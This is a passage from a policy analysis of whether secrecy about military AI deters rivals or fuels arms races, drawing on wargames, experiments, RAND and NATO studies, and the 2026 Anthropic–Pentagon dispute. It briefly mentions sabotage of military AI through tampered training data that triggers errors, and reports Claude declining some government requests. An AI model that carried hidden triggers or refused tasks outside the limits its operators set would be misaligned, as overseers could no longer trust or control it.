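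Nuclear weapons also change slowly. A bomb built in 1969 could still destroy a city decades later, so Israel's enemies could keep the same rough estimate of its power for years. A rival's estimate of an AI system may be out of date within months, and a cautious planner will assume the system has improved since. A state that relied on ambiguity about its AI would therefore have to adjust it constantly to keep a rival worried but not desperate, and Saddam failed to adjust to one change in American thinking.

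Proving that a capability is gone would also be harder with AI. Iraq could dig up the remains of bombs it had destroyed and show them to inspectors, but a government that deleted a dangerous AI model could not show that it had kept no copy.

The United States and China have no patron to shield them as Nixon shielded Israel, but neither is likely to invade another nuclear power over a bluff about AI. A smaller, non-nuclear state that hinted at a secret AI weapon to frighten a neighbour would be closer to Saddam's position, especially if a hostile great power believed the hint.

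## Wargames, experiments and scenario studies

In wargames and laboratory experiments, researchers can give two groups the same crisis and change only what each group knows about its rival. Historians cannot test in this way whether a more open Saddam would have changed the approach to the Iraq war. Few researchers have run such comparisons with military AI, and the available studies are small or abstract, or concern cyber weapons instead.

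### A rival whose AI is unknown

The most direct test is *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In early 2023, CSIS ran two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State.

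The organisers divided the players at random into two groups and gave them identical briefings except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew Purple's AI capabilities, which were about equal to Green's. The other knew that Purple had military AI but not how its leaders and forces used it. Purple followed a script, unknown to the players, and escalated every round.

The first round was a crisis without fighting. Each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in average severity.

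Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple. The uninformed players also emphasized diplomacy more, and hoped surveillance would show whether Purple's AI might misread their intentions. They worried that Purple would notice the extra surveillance and send forces in response, but decided the information was worth the risk.

Their choices were less cautious than this discussion suggests. The informed group chose the mildest options, mostly diplomacy and intelligence gathering, ten times, compared with four times for the uninformed group. The uninformed players chose level 3 options 60% of the time, partly to test Purple's abilities and resolve, compared with 36% for the informed players. Uncertainty therefore made players seek information, but often by provoking the rival to see how it would react.

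In the second round, Purple struck two bases belonging to Green's ally and killed four Green military advisers. The players chose a military response and rated its risk of leading to nuclear war. Again, the groups did not differ significantly. In discussion, informed players favoured confusing the AI that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis. Uninformed players preferred to destroy Purple's weapons because they knew too little about how Purple made decisions.

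The only significant difference came in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green itself and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The informed players chose limited strikes, while the uninformed players chose a stronger conventional attack, which they hoped would shock Purple into stopping. The groups' ratings of nuclear risk still did not differ significantly.

This result counts against the "black curtain" argument, because Purple drew a heavier counterattack when it hid its AI. But Purple was always the aggressor, so the game could not test whether hidden AI would deter Green from starting a war.

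The evidence is also thin. CSIS reported six main comparisons between the groups, which would carry about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if they were independent and used the usual 5% threshold. With so few players, the five comparisons that found no difference could have missed real effects. Players also talked within their groups, so a few persuasive people could have influenced everyone's choices.

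The comparison also cannot separate the effect of knowing Purple's strength from the effect of reassurance, because the informed players learned that Purple was no stronger than Green. Players told that Purple was far ahead might have reacted more strongly than those left guessing. CSIS recommends testing several levels of AI capability and including more players from outside the United States, but it does not appear to have done so yet. The Futures Lab, which ran the AI games, published no repeat of them in December 2025 or January 2026, and the July 2025 game featured in CSIS's *Wargaming and Scenarios* is about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan.

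### Secret exploits and known weaknesses

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, which leaders use to control their nuclear weapons. Over two years, 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute. The players ranged from students to senior officials, and 71% were American.

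Each team faced up to two scenarios. In the first, the rival stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a secret exploit that could stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons, some learned that the rival had such an exploit against them, some were in both positions, and the rest were in neither.

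| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had encouraged nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work if they tried to use them. Many strategists had instead expected the weakness to be the main danger, because a state that might lose control of its nuclear weapons has a reason to fire them early.

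The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on its command system, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Many players regarded a cyberattack on nuclear command as a mild option because it was covert.

Players were also more confident in the exploit than the briefing justified. The briefing described the exploit and the weakness in almost the same words, with the same doubts about how long the effect would last, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the weakness. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

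These results suggest that a clandestine capability can be dangerous in a crisis because its owner sees a chance to win that may soon disappear. The teams with a weakness show how a rival might react if it found out about the capability. They became more cautious about using nuclear weapons, which gives some support to the "black curtain" argument. But some also accepted a higher risk of accidental use by planning to let junior commanders or automated systems launch the weapons, so that retaliation would not depend on the compromised network.

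The game's main weakness is that the exploit was unrealistically powerful. Schneider and colleagues designed it that way to see whether even an extreme capability would change decisions. They think such an exploit would be unlikely in reality unless the target had a highly centralised system with few backups. The teams also had no live opponent, so they wrote plans but never saw how a rival would respond.

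The figures for nuclear use are based on few teams. If the organisers divided the teams evenly, 21% is about six teams and 11% about three. The difference between the two percentages could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is more reliable. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons had one would be roughly one in 500.

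Uncertainty made players hit harder in one game and hold back in the other, perhaps because they were uncertain about different things. CSIS's players did not know how their rival's AI worked, but they trusted the conventional weapons they used to respond. The teams with a weakness doubted that their own nuclear weapons would fire. A hidden capability may therefore be more likely to restrain a rival if it threatens the weapons the rival would use to respond.

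### Laboratory experiments on arming and attack

Neither game let players build up their forces, but a laboratory experiment in *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021) did. Two participants repeatedly earned money from a task and could spend some of it on weapons. The one with more weapons could pay to strike the other, which wiped out almost all of the victim's future earnings and prevented retaliation.

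Abbink and colleagues compared four versions of the game and found that deterrence was stronger when participants could not see each other's weapons. This is the clearest experimental support for the "black curtain" argument. Secrecy probably strengthened deterrence because only the better-armed participant could strike, and participants could not be sure they had more weapons than their opponent.

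The result is about attacks and does not show that hidden stocks reduced spending on weapons. In the version with mutually beneficial trade, participants were less likely to attack each other but did not necessarily spend less on arms.

In the worked example of hidden arming, secrecy made war more likely because a defender who armed openly was always safe. In the laboratory experiment, a participant who openly held fewer weapons than the other was vulnerable, so hiding their number could protect the weaker side. The experiment may therefore be more informative about a state that has fallen behind than about one strong enough to deter attack openly.

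The experiment also leaves out important features of a contest between nuclear powers. One strike almost ruined the victim and made retaliation impossible, whereas the United States and China could both retaliate after an attack. Participants risked only money, and they knew the rules and what a strike would do. A government facing untested AI weapons does not know how many its rival has or how well they work.

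Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) also tested preventive war. A rising power offered a declining power a deal, and the declining power could accept it or fight. The rising power then became more likely to win any later war. The declining power fought less often when this shift was small and when the rising power could bind itself to a future deal. Communication and repeated interaction also made war less likely, and high costs of fighting almost eliminated it if the first offer was generous enough.

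The experiment did not vary what participants knew about the other side's strength, so it is only indirect evidence about secrecy. The result about costs fits Debs and Monteiro's prediction that a state will not start a preventive war that would cost it more than the shift in power. The other results suggest that secrecy could do harm, because a government that hides its AI programme cannot easily show that the coming shift in power is small, or prove that it is keeping a promise to limit the programme.

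There appear to be no published survey experiments on how people would react to a rival's secret weapon. Researchers could tell one group that a rival had a specific number of AI weapons and another group that the number was unknown, then ask both whether to spend more on defence. Such a survey would measure opinions rather than decisions, but it could include far more people than a wargame.

### Telling a malfunction from an attack

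Secrecy can also make it harder for a government to understand what has happened to its own systems. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to explore how an attack on AI used by armed forces or in critical infrastructure might lead to a wider conflict. One of its main findings is that an ordinary AI malfunction is hard to distinguish from deliberate interference, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust.

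Accidental AI failures are hard to distinguish from sabotage. An AI system may mistake a truck for a missile launcher because it has never seen that kind of truck in snow, or because someone tampered with its training data. In both cases, the system works normally until it meets an input that triggers the error. Even if investigators find signs of tampering, they may not know who was responsible.

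A government's conclusion will then depend heavily on what it already suspects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system has a 5% chance of failing by itself in any week and that a rival has a 1% chance of sabotaging it. Ignoring the few weeks when both happen,

chance that a failure is sabotage = 1 ÷ (1 + 5) = about 17%.

If a crisis raises the weekly chance of sabotage to 10%, the probability that the same failure is sabotage is 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%. The government might reasonably ignore the failure in peacetime but, in a crisis, treat it as the start of an attack.

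Overconfidence makes this worse. If the government wrongly believes that its system fails by itself in only 1% of weeks, it will put the chance of sabotage in a crisis at 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. A government is more likely to make this mistake if its programme has hidden test results from outside experts or rushed the tests.

An accused rival would struggle to prove its innocence, because it would have to show that none of its secret cyber units was involved. The government whose system failed may also refuse to share the evidence, because records of the failure could reveal how to cause another. MAIM would make any serious failure look more suspicious, because states would have announced that they were ready to sabotage each other's projects.

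RAND also finds that if others believe a country's military AI is vulnerable, its defences become less credible to adversaries and allies. This gives governments a reason to hide malfunctions. However, RAND recommends that they review serious incidents and share information about them with allies. It also recommends that rival governments have clear red lines and ways to contact each other. RAND's scenarios were not games with players, so they show how a misunderstanding could arise but not how often one would.

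The same doubt arises when an AI weapon attacks someone, because its owner may claim that it malfunctioned and the victim cannot easily check. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects adversaries to use such excuses and advises NATO not to adjust its red lines in response. Keeping them fixed would discourage false excuses, but NATO might then retaliate for a real accident.

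### NATO's case for ambiguity

Kunertova's report, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is unusual in openly recommending that NATO "deter by ambiguity". It proposes that the alliance show that its AI can survive attacks but hide how its most sensitive systems work, so that adversaries could not judge what they would lose by attacking. NATO would warn them of serious consequences without saying exactly what would trigger a response or what form it would take.

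The report draws on interviews and a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars in Washington. Participants considered a large attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses by how likely they were to escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming. They thought a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics would be highly escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory. They also thought the choice of target, physical damage and casualties mattered more than whether the attacker had used AI.

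The workshop did not compare an adversary that could see into NATO's systems with one that could not, so the ranking is not evidence that ambiguity deters. Kunertova argues that ambiguity would protect NATO's advantage without inspiring adversaries to build new countermeasures. But in one of the report's own scenarios, exaggerated claims and gaps in information make governments fear that they are falling behind, even though AI brings no decisive military advantage. They rush autonomous weapons forward before completing safety checks, and nuclear powers mistake routine exercises for preparations to attack.

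All three arms-race risks therefore appear in a future where governments cannot tell what their rivals' AI can do. Kunertova could reply that NATO would hide technical details while avoiding hype, but an adversary might still exaggerate what it could not see. The details could also be stolen, since the experts listed espionage in suppliers' laboratories among the most likely hostile actions against military AI.

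### Hours of crisis and years of competition

The wargames about AI and cyber weapons covered a few decisions in a single crisis. Each session of Schneider and colleagues' game took about three hours. Arms races develop over years, so the games can provide evidence about the chance of war, some evidence about neglect of safety, and almost none about faster arming.

Some role-playing games cover longer periods. In the game described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), players represent organisations such as Alphabet and Tencent and choose which AI technologies to develop. Each turn, they negotiate and then take public and private actions, so they can say one thing and secretly do another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games it covers.

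This supports the view that secrets would be hard to keep, but players may steal more readily than governments because they face no real punishment. Neither work compares open races with secretive ones. Both are more useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed than for measuring the effect of secrecy.

The lack of real consequences could distort players' behaviour in either direction. They may be more willing to start a war because they will not have to live with it, or more willing to back down because they will not lose any territory. Schneider and colleagues note Schelling's recollection that players could become so absorbed that a game seemed real. One of their players reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Even so, the 21% rate of nuclear use is not a forecast. Differences between groups are more informative, because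 players in every group faced the same artificial conditions.

More games would help, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments to pay for them. AI players could make it cheaper to run many games, but they would need to behave enough like people. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI plays two nuclear powers in a crisis, and say that the cause of escalation in such games is still unknown.

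Even a larger game would leave out the domestic politics that added to American fears of a missile gap. Players in a three-hour crisis game have no budgets to defend or voters to persuade, so they have less reason to exaggerate what a rival might be hiding.

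## What is hidden and shown in military AI today

The United States, China and Russia each publish some facts about their military AI and withhold others. American secrecy is the easiest to describe, because Congress, the courts and the press force a good deal of information into the open. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese and Russian military AI comes from American officials, who often speak anonymously and whose departments tend to get more funding when a rival looks strong.

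### American programmes

The US government is open about its aims. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed every branch of the armed forces to adopt AI and said they needed to "accelerate like hell", according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express as *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). Some of the spending is public too. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and expects to spend $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029 on drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft.

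The Pentagon reveals much less about what its systems can do. Its intelligence agencies may classify some or all of their AI spending, and the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. Toh and Ayoub complain that Congress and the public often cannot find out which types of system the Pentagon is adopting, or whether they are effective and safe. This secrecy stems from commercial interests as well as concern about foreign rivals. Companies own many of the systems and guard the details, so the Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to check what it has bought.

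### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, revealed facts that the Pentagon had not published. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued over these limits. The emails were released through one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

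Anthropic and the courts disclosed other details. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. According to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government also gave evidence of Claude declining requests from researchers at one agency, and of Anthropic objecting that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

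A foreign intelligence service could learn from all this what kinds of work the Americans give Claude and that officials fear it might refuse a task in battle, but not how well Claude does the work.

The leaks are also inconsistent. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let the military use its AI to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view disputed this and described an offer the company had made on missile defence. A defence official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a similar exchange, but said it happened in January and concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile.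 A reader would learn very little about American missile defences from these accounts.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred it from military contracts. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The designation that the appeals court had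 upheld was still in force then.

The limits that companies publish can also be hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts did not allow the military to use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Toh and Ayoub report that a successful entry in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, launched that January, included plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. A rival would struggle to tell whether relaying orders in this way counts as directing a weapon.

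### Chinese and Russian programmes

China is more open about what its armed forces want than its reputation for secrecy suggests. *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by Sam Bresnick and colleagues at Georgetown University, describes thousands of purchasing requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. The PLA asked for AI to pilot uncrewed vehicles, track ships and identify targets on land, at sea and in space. It also asked for tools to make deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings.

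Bresnick and his colleagues think the PLA is making real progress, for instance on swarms of drones that coordinate their attacks. But they warn that Chinese state media may oversell new weapons. The PLA also has little combat experience and lacks much of the data needed to train military AI, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars. The PLA's requests are therefore better evidence of what it is trying to build than of how well its systems would work in a war. The most sensitive requests presumably never appear in public.

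Russia has announced ambitious goals and shown some of its weapons in use. In 2014, its military planners aimed to make 30% of its combat power autonomous by 2025. In 2018, its forces tested an uncrewed armed vehicle in Syria, which lost its signal and missed its targets. Its Lancet drone, which originally relied on a human pilot, now has some ability to choose targets by itself. Russia has tested such weapons in the war in Ukraine, where they are harder to hide than a prototype in a laboratory.

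According to The Indian Express, agents from all three countries watch each other's factories, military displays and arms deals for clues. These methods work better for counting drones than for learning how much control humans keep over them. The same drone might be able to attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software.

Two American officials said that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions by itself. Bresnick and his colleagues add that the PLA might be tempted to use AI in place of its inexperienced officers, whereas American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". If American planners cannot tell whether a Chinese commander still has to approve each strike, those preparing for the worst case would assume that the strikes need no human approval.

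### The Beijing parade and the factory in Ohio

The clearest recent case of one country reacting to another began at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China showed several models of drone designed to fly autonomously into battle beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such drones lagged behind China's, according to three defence and intelligence officials quoted by The Indian Express. The US government pressed American companies to do more. In March 2026, the defence company Anduril began producing similar-looking drones at a factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official described this as part of the effort to close the gap.

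China therefore sped up its rival by showing its weapons. If China had kept the drones secret, the United States might have reacted later, unless American intelligence had discovered them anyway. Supporters of secrecy can cite the case as evidence that concealment sometimes slows an arms race.

However, the parade showed only that China had built the drones, not how well their software would work in combat, so American officials still had to guess at part of the threat. Test results might have reassured them if the tests had failed, or alarmed them more if the tests had succeeded.

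The reaction was also modest. The parade may have brought production forward by three months, but the US Air Force was already developing drones of this kind and Anduril already had a production schedule. Anduril and the officials who support the programme also benefit from the belief that China is ahead, much as the Air Force benefited from belief in a missile gap.

American programmes may have influenced China in a similar way. Bresnick and his colleagues found Chinese requests for large numbers of cheap drones, like those the Pentagon wants to buy through its Replicator programme. Other requests looked "strikingly similar" to a publicly known American project to connect troops, weapons and command centres across the armed forces. China may have copied these ideas, or the two militaries may have found similar solutions to the same problems.

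The Pentagon created Project Maven, its best-known military AI programme, in 2017. General Jack Shanahan, who helped set it up, said the military needed AI because it was collecting more drone footage and other data than its staff could analyse. A year earlier, a Chinese company had flown 67 drones in unison at an air show, where an animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. The timing alone is not good evidence that Maven was a response to China.

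### Searching for mobile nuclear missiles

The classified American programmes to find mobile launchers, which Reuters disclosed in 2018, could have more serious effects than a new drone. The Japan Times reported that, if the research succeeded, AI would search satellite images and other data for signs of launch preparations faster and more accurately than human analysts.

The United States has since improved related technology through Maven, whose software now combines satellite and drone images with data from radar and infrared sensors that can find objects through cloud and darkness. Toh and Ayoub report that the military has used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. But finding a vehicle in Yemen is probably much easier than finding a missile launcher deep inside China, so Maven's progress is only indirect evidence of how well the classified programmes might work.

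China is also trying to locate weapons that the United States relies on for retaliation. It has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, and Bresnick and his colleagues say it hopes to eventually track American submarines around the world.

Countries use mobile launchers because an enemy that cannot find them all cannot be sure of preventing retaliation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country has 40 launchers and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one. The table shows how the outcome changes with that chance.

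| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives | Launchers needed to keep that chance at 98.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 98.5% | 40 |
| 95% | 2 | 87% | About 82 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 33% | About 420 |

The defender can be fairly confident of retaliating if the attacker destroys 90% of its launchers, but not if the attacker destroys 99%. If the attacker kept its software secret, the defender would struggle to tell which figure was right. A cautious defender that prepared for 99% by building more launchers would need over ten times as many as it would for 90%.

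The calculation assumes that the attacker's success against one launcher does not affect its success against the others. In practice, a decoy that fools an AI system once may fool it many times. This would help the defender, but without access to the attacker's software, the defender could not be sure its decoys worked.

The defender would be arming faster if it built more launchers. It might instead plan to fire its missiles as soon as it was warned of an attack, which would raise the chance of an accidental war. It might also let junior commanders launch missiles without approval from above, as some teams did in Schneider and colleagues' wargame.

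The danger would probably be greatest during a crisis. The blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases in peacetime. They would send the launchers out to hide if they feared an attack. If they no longer trusted hiding to protect the launchers, they would have more reason to fire first.

A speculative essay about the mid-2030s compares open and secret preparations for a disarming attack. If a country openly showed that it could destroy its rival's nuclear forces, the rival might give in without a fight, but it would also work on countermeasures. Secret preparations would give the rival less reason to develop countermeasures, but they would prevent retaliation only if the country attacked.

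Leaving a rival in doubt could combine the disadvantages of both approaches. The rival would know enough to start building tunnels, decoys and extra missiles, but would not be sure enough of defeat to give in. It might be more cautious in peacetime, as the "black curtain" argument predicts. But if it believed an attack was imminent, the same doubt could make it more likely to use its missiles before it lost them.

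### Whether there is an AI arms race

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, says the United States, China and Russia are all building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Mutually assured destruction works because each side knows that the other could still destroy it after being attacked, and a rival doesn't have that knowledge about a drone swarm that is kept secret.

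By contrast, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, claims that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy. Luckey and Sankar disagree about whether deterrence is working, but both their companies would profit if governments bought more military AI.

The head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the United States was in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, and rejected the term "arms race". On this view, the ability to quickly produce specialised nuclear weapons discourages rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons.

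The administrator's example is Aires Tide, an 11-foot test vehicle. A commercial AI model running on classified computers helped design it, and engineers 3D-printed it. The article is selective disclosure because it describes the vehicle and the design method, while the model's other work stays on computers isolated from outside networks.

The distinction makes sense if an arms race means building ever larger stockpiles, but it may not reassure a rival. The rival can estimate how many warheads the United States has, but not how many new types its laboratories could design in the next two years. If it plans for the worst, it would have to prepare for weapons that do not yet exist, so a capabilities race could still speed up arming.

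Spending partly supports Paul Scharre's view that this is a competition to adopt AI rather than an arms race. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomous systems was about 1.3% of its $1 trillion budget, close to his estimate of 1% for AI. However, Toh and Ayoub explain that the request covers much more than AI and leaves out many uses of AI in other weapons and in administration. Classified spending makes the true share even harder to estimate.

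Scharre also worries about a different kind of competition, a possible "arms race in speed", which he described in his interview with Rodriguez. In such a race, armed forces would hand more decisions to machines because they feared their rivals would react faster. This could lead them to adopt systems before testing them properly, and it would raise the chance of war if machines escalated a clash before leaders could intervene.

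There is some evidence of this pressure. According to The Republic, Michael said he had come to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle, because the United States wanted to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and other machines to compete with countries such as China that could do the same. His argument is about what China could do, so it doesn't require knowing what China has done. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its central work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians. They link the broader push for speed partly to competition with China, but American officials also want to speed up a purchasing system they have long considered too slow.

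Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, compares AI to electricity, which changed armed forces without anyone calling it an arms race. The comparison works for software that predicts when an engine will need repairs, but less well for armed drones, which one country can build specifically to defeat another's. Bresnick and his colleagues think parallel American and Chinese work on targeting and cyber operations could lead to a rapid cycle of changes in which any advantage would be brief.

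### Copied models and hidden faults

The Pentagon cannot keep all the technology behind its AI systems secret because much of it comes from commercial models. Elbaum notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. He attributes much of this to Chinese companies training their models on American models' answers. Those answers also let a foreign government see what the underlying technology can do before deciding how much to fear it.

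A rival that copies a model still lacks the military system's classified data, its connections to weapons and sensors, and the experience of the people who use it. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to add these as quickly as possible and to arrange a period of exclusive access to important new models before their public release. This would preserve an American lead, but rivals would regularly go through periods when they could not test the models themselves and might have more reason to assume the worst.

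Secrecy can also leave faults uncorrected. The law professor Ashley Deeks, writing in Just Security, describes a "double black box". The outer box is the classification that prevents the public, and often Congress, from seeing how the government makes national security decisions. The inner box is the AI, whose users and even programmers often cannot tell how it reached a recommendation. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers in the Anthropic case similarly argued that the nature of AI models is "staggeringly enormous and opaque".

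Deeks argues that working in secret can make officials careless and too quick to agree with each other. Outsiders with different aims can help correct this, but they need access.

Combat can also reveal faults. Toh and Ayoub report that drones from American start-ups proved unreliable in Ukraine and that fairly basic jamming could defeat them. Their makers learned this while the United States was not at war with Russia. If a system is kept secret for a future war, its faults might not appear until its owner needs it in combat.

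Deeks suggests that technology companies could provide a partial check on secret government programmes because they have expertise, as well as information or infrastructure that the government needs. The Anthropic dispute shows why this may be difficult. The company told the Pentagon that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then excluded it from military contracts. But the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had its own reliability concern, namely that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

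The exclusion may influence other companies. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials warned that companies could not promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon might punish them for any safeguard it disliked. If they are right, fewer companies working on secret programmes will challenge them.

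Some hidden faults could mislead both sides. Bresnick and his colleagues say that several of the decision-making tools the PLA has requested would rely on public data, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images. A rival might flood these sources with false information to confuse the AI. But a rival that didn't know how the AI interpreted the data could accidentally make a harmless troop movement look like preparation for an attack.

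AI may also make some military secrets harder to keep. Scharre notes that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence and satellite images clearly showed Russian preparations, and the United States helped win European allies' support by sharing declassified intelligence with them. Better AI analysis could make it harder to assemble an army for a surprise attack. But Russia attacked even after its preparations were exposed. Scharre also expects the quality of a country's algorithms to be much harder to judge than its number of tanks.

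### Why restraint is harder to see than arming

Reports about current programmes are more likely to reveal an arms race than successful deterrence. When a government builds weapons in response to a rival, it leaves evidence in budgets, factories and contracts, but a decision not to attack for fear of a secret weapon may leave no public evidence.

Fortune (2026) reports that, after the US raid on Venezuela, President Trump said the military had used a "discombobulator" that made enemy equipment "not work". Nothing in his description shows that the weapon used AI, but the statement is close to the approach recommended in the "black curtain" argument. Rivals learned that the United States claimed to have a powerful weapon, but not how to defend against it. If another government abandoned an attack because of this claim, it would have little reason to say so.

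Present behaviour supports the view that rivals respond to possible threats by arming more than the view that secrecy restrains them. But the best-documented response followed a parade, and there is no equally clear case of a country expanding its military AI because of something its rival had hidden. Michael's argument about China comes closest, though he might have wanted fewer restrictions on American weapons anyway. The most secret programmes could strengthen or weaken this conclusion, since rivals may know nothing about some of them and may already be responding to others in secret.

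## The record of inspections, declarations and hotlines

Rivals seldom let each other inspect their military programmes, even though both should gain from doing so if secrecy makes them arm against imaginary threats. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit.

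### Why states with nothing to hide keep inspectors out

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm, and its rival may respond by attacking or by arming too. The first state can arm secretly, though each attempt may fail. If it accepts inspections, its rival is more likely to catch an attempt but may also learn where to strike or whom to recruit as a spy.

An agreement not to arm has to make cheating unattractive. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, this requires

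(chance that cheating ends the agreement) × (costs the agreement avoids) ≥ (chance of finishing the weapon) × (gain from having it) − (cost of trying).

Cheating ends the agreement if the rival catches the attempt, or if it succeeds and the rival sees the weapon. But inspectors must not learn so much that their government would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

In this made-up example, everything in dispute is worth 100. A conflict today would give the inspecting state 80 and the other state 10, and destroy the rest. With a finished weapon, the other state could get 70 from a conflict. Each attempt to build the weapon reduces the other state's payoff by 1 and succeeds 10% of the time. The inspecting state's spies and satellites catch 20% of attempts, and inspectors would catch more. The table uses Coe and Vaynman's formulas, with future payoffs losing 1% of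 their value each period.

| Conflict value that shifts to the inspecting state with each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | No limit | Yes |
| 1 | 47% | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | No |

In the last row, inspections good enough to deter cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather fight than honour the agreement. In the first row, inspectors learn only whether the other state is arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that in that case an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and that the inspections never have to be perfect.

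A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing forbidden to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors as an attempt to protect Saddam from American plots. A rival that treats every refusal as proof of a secret weapon will often be wrong.

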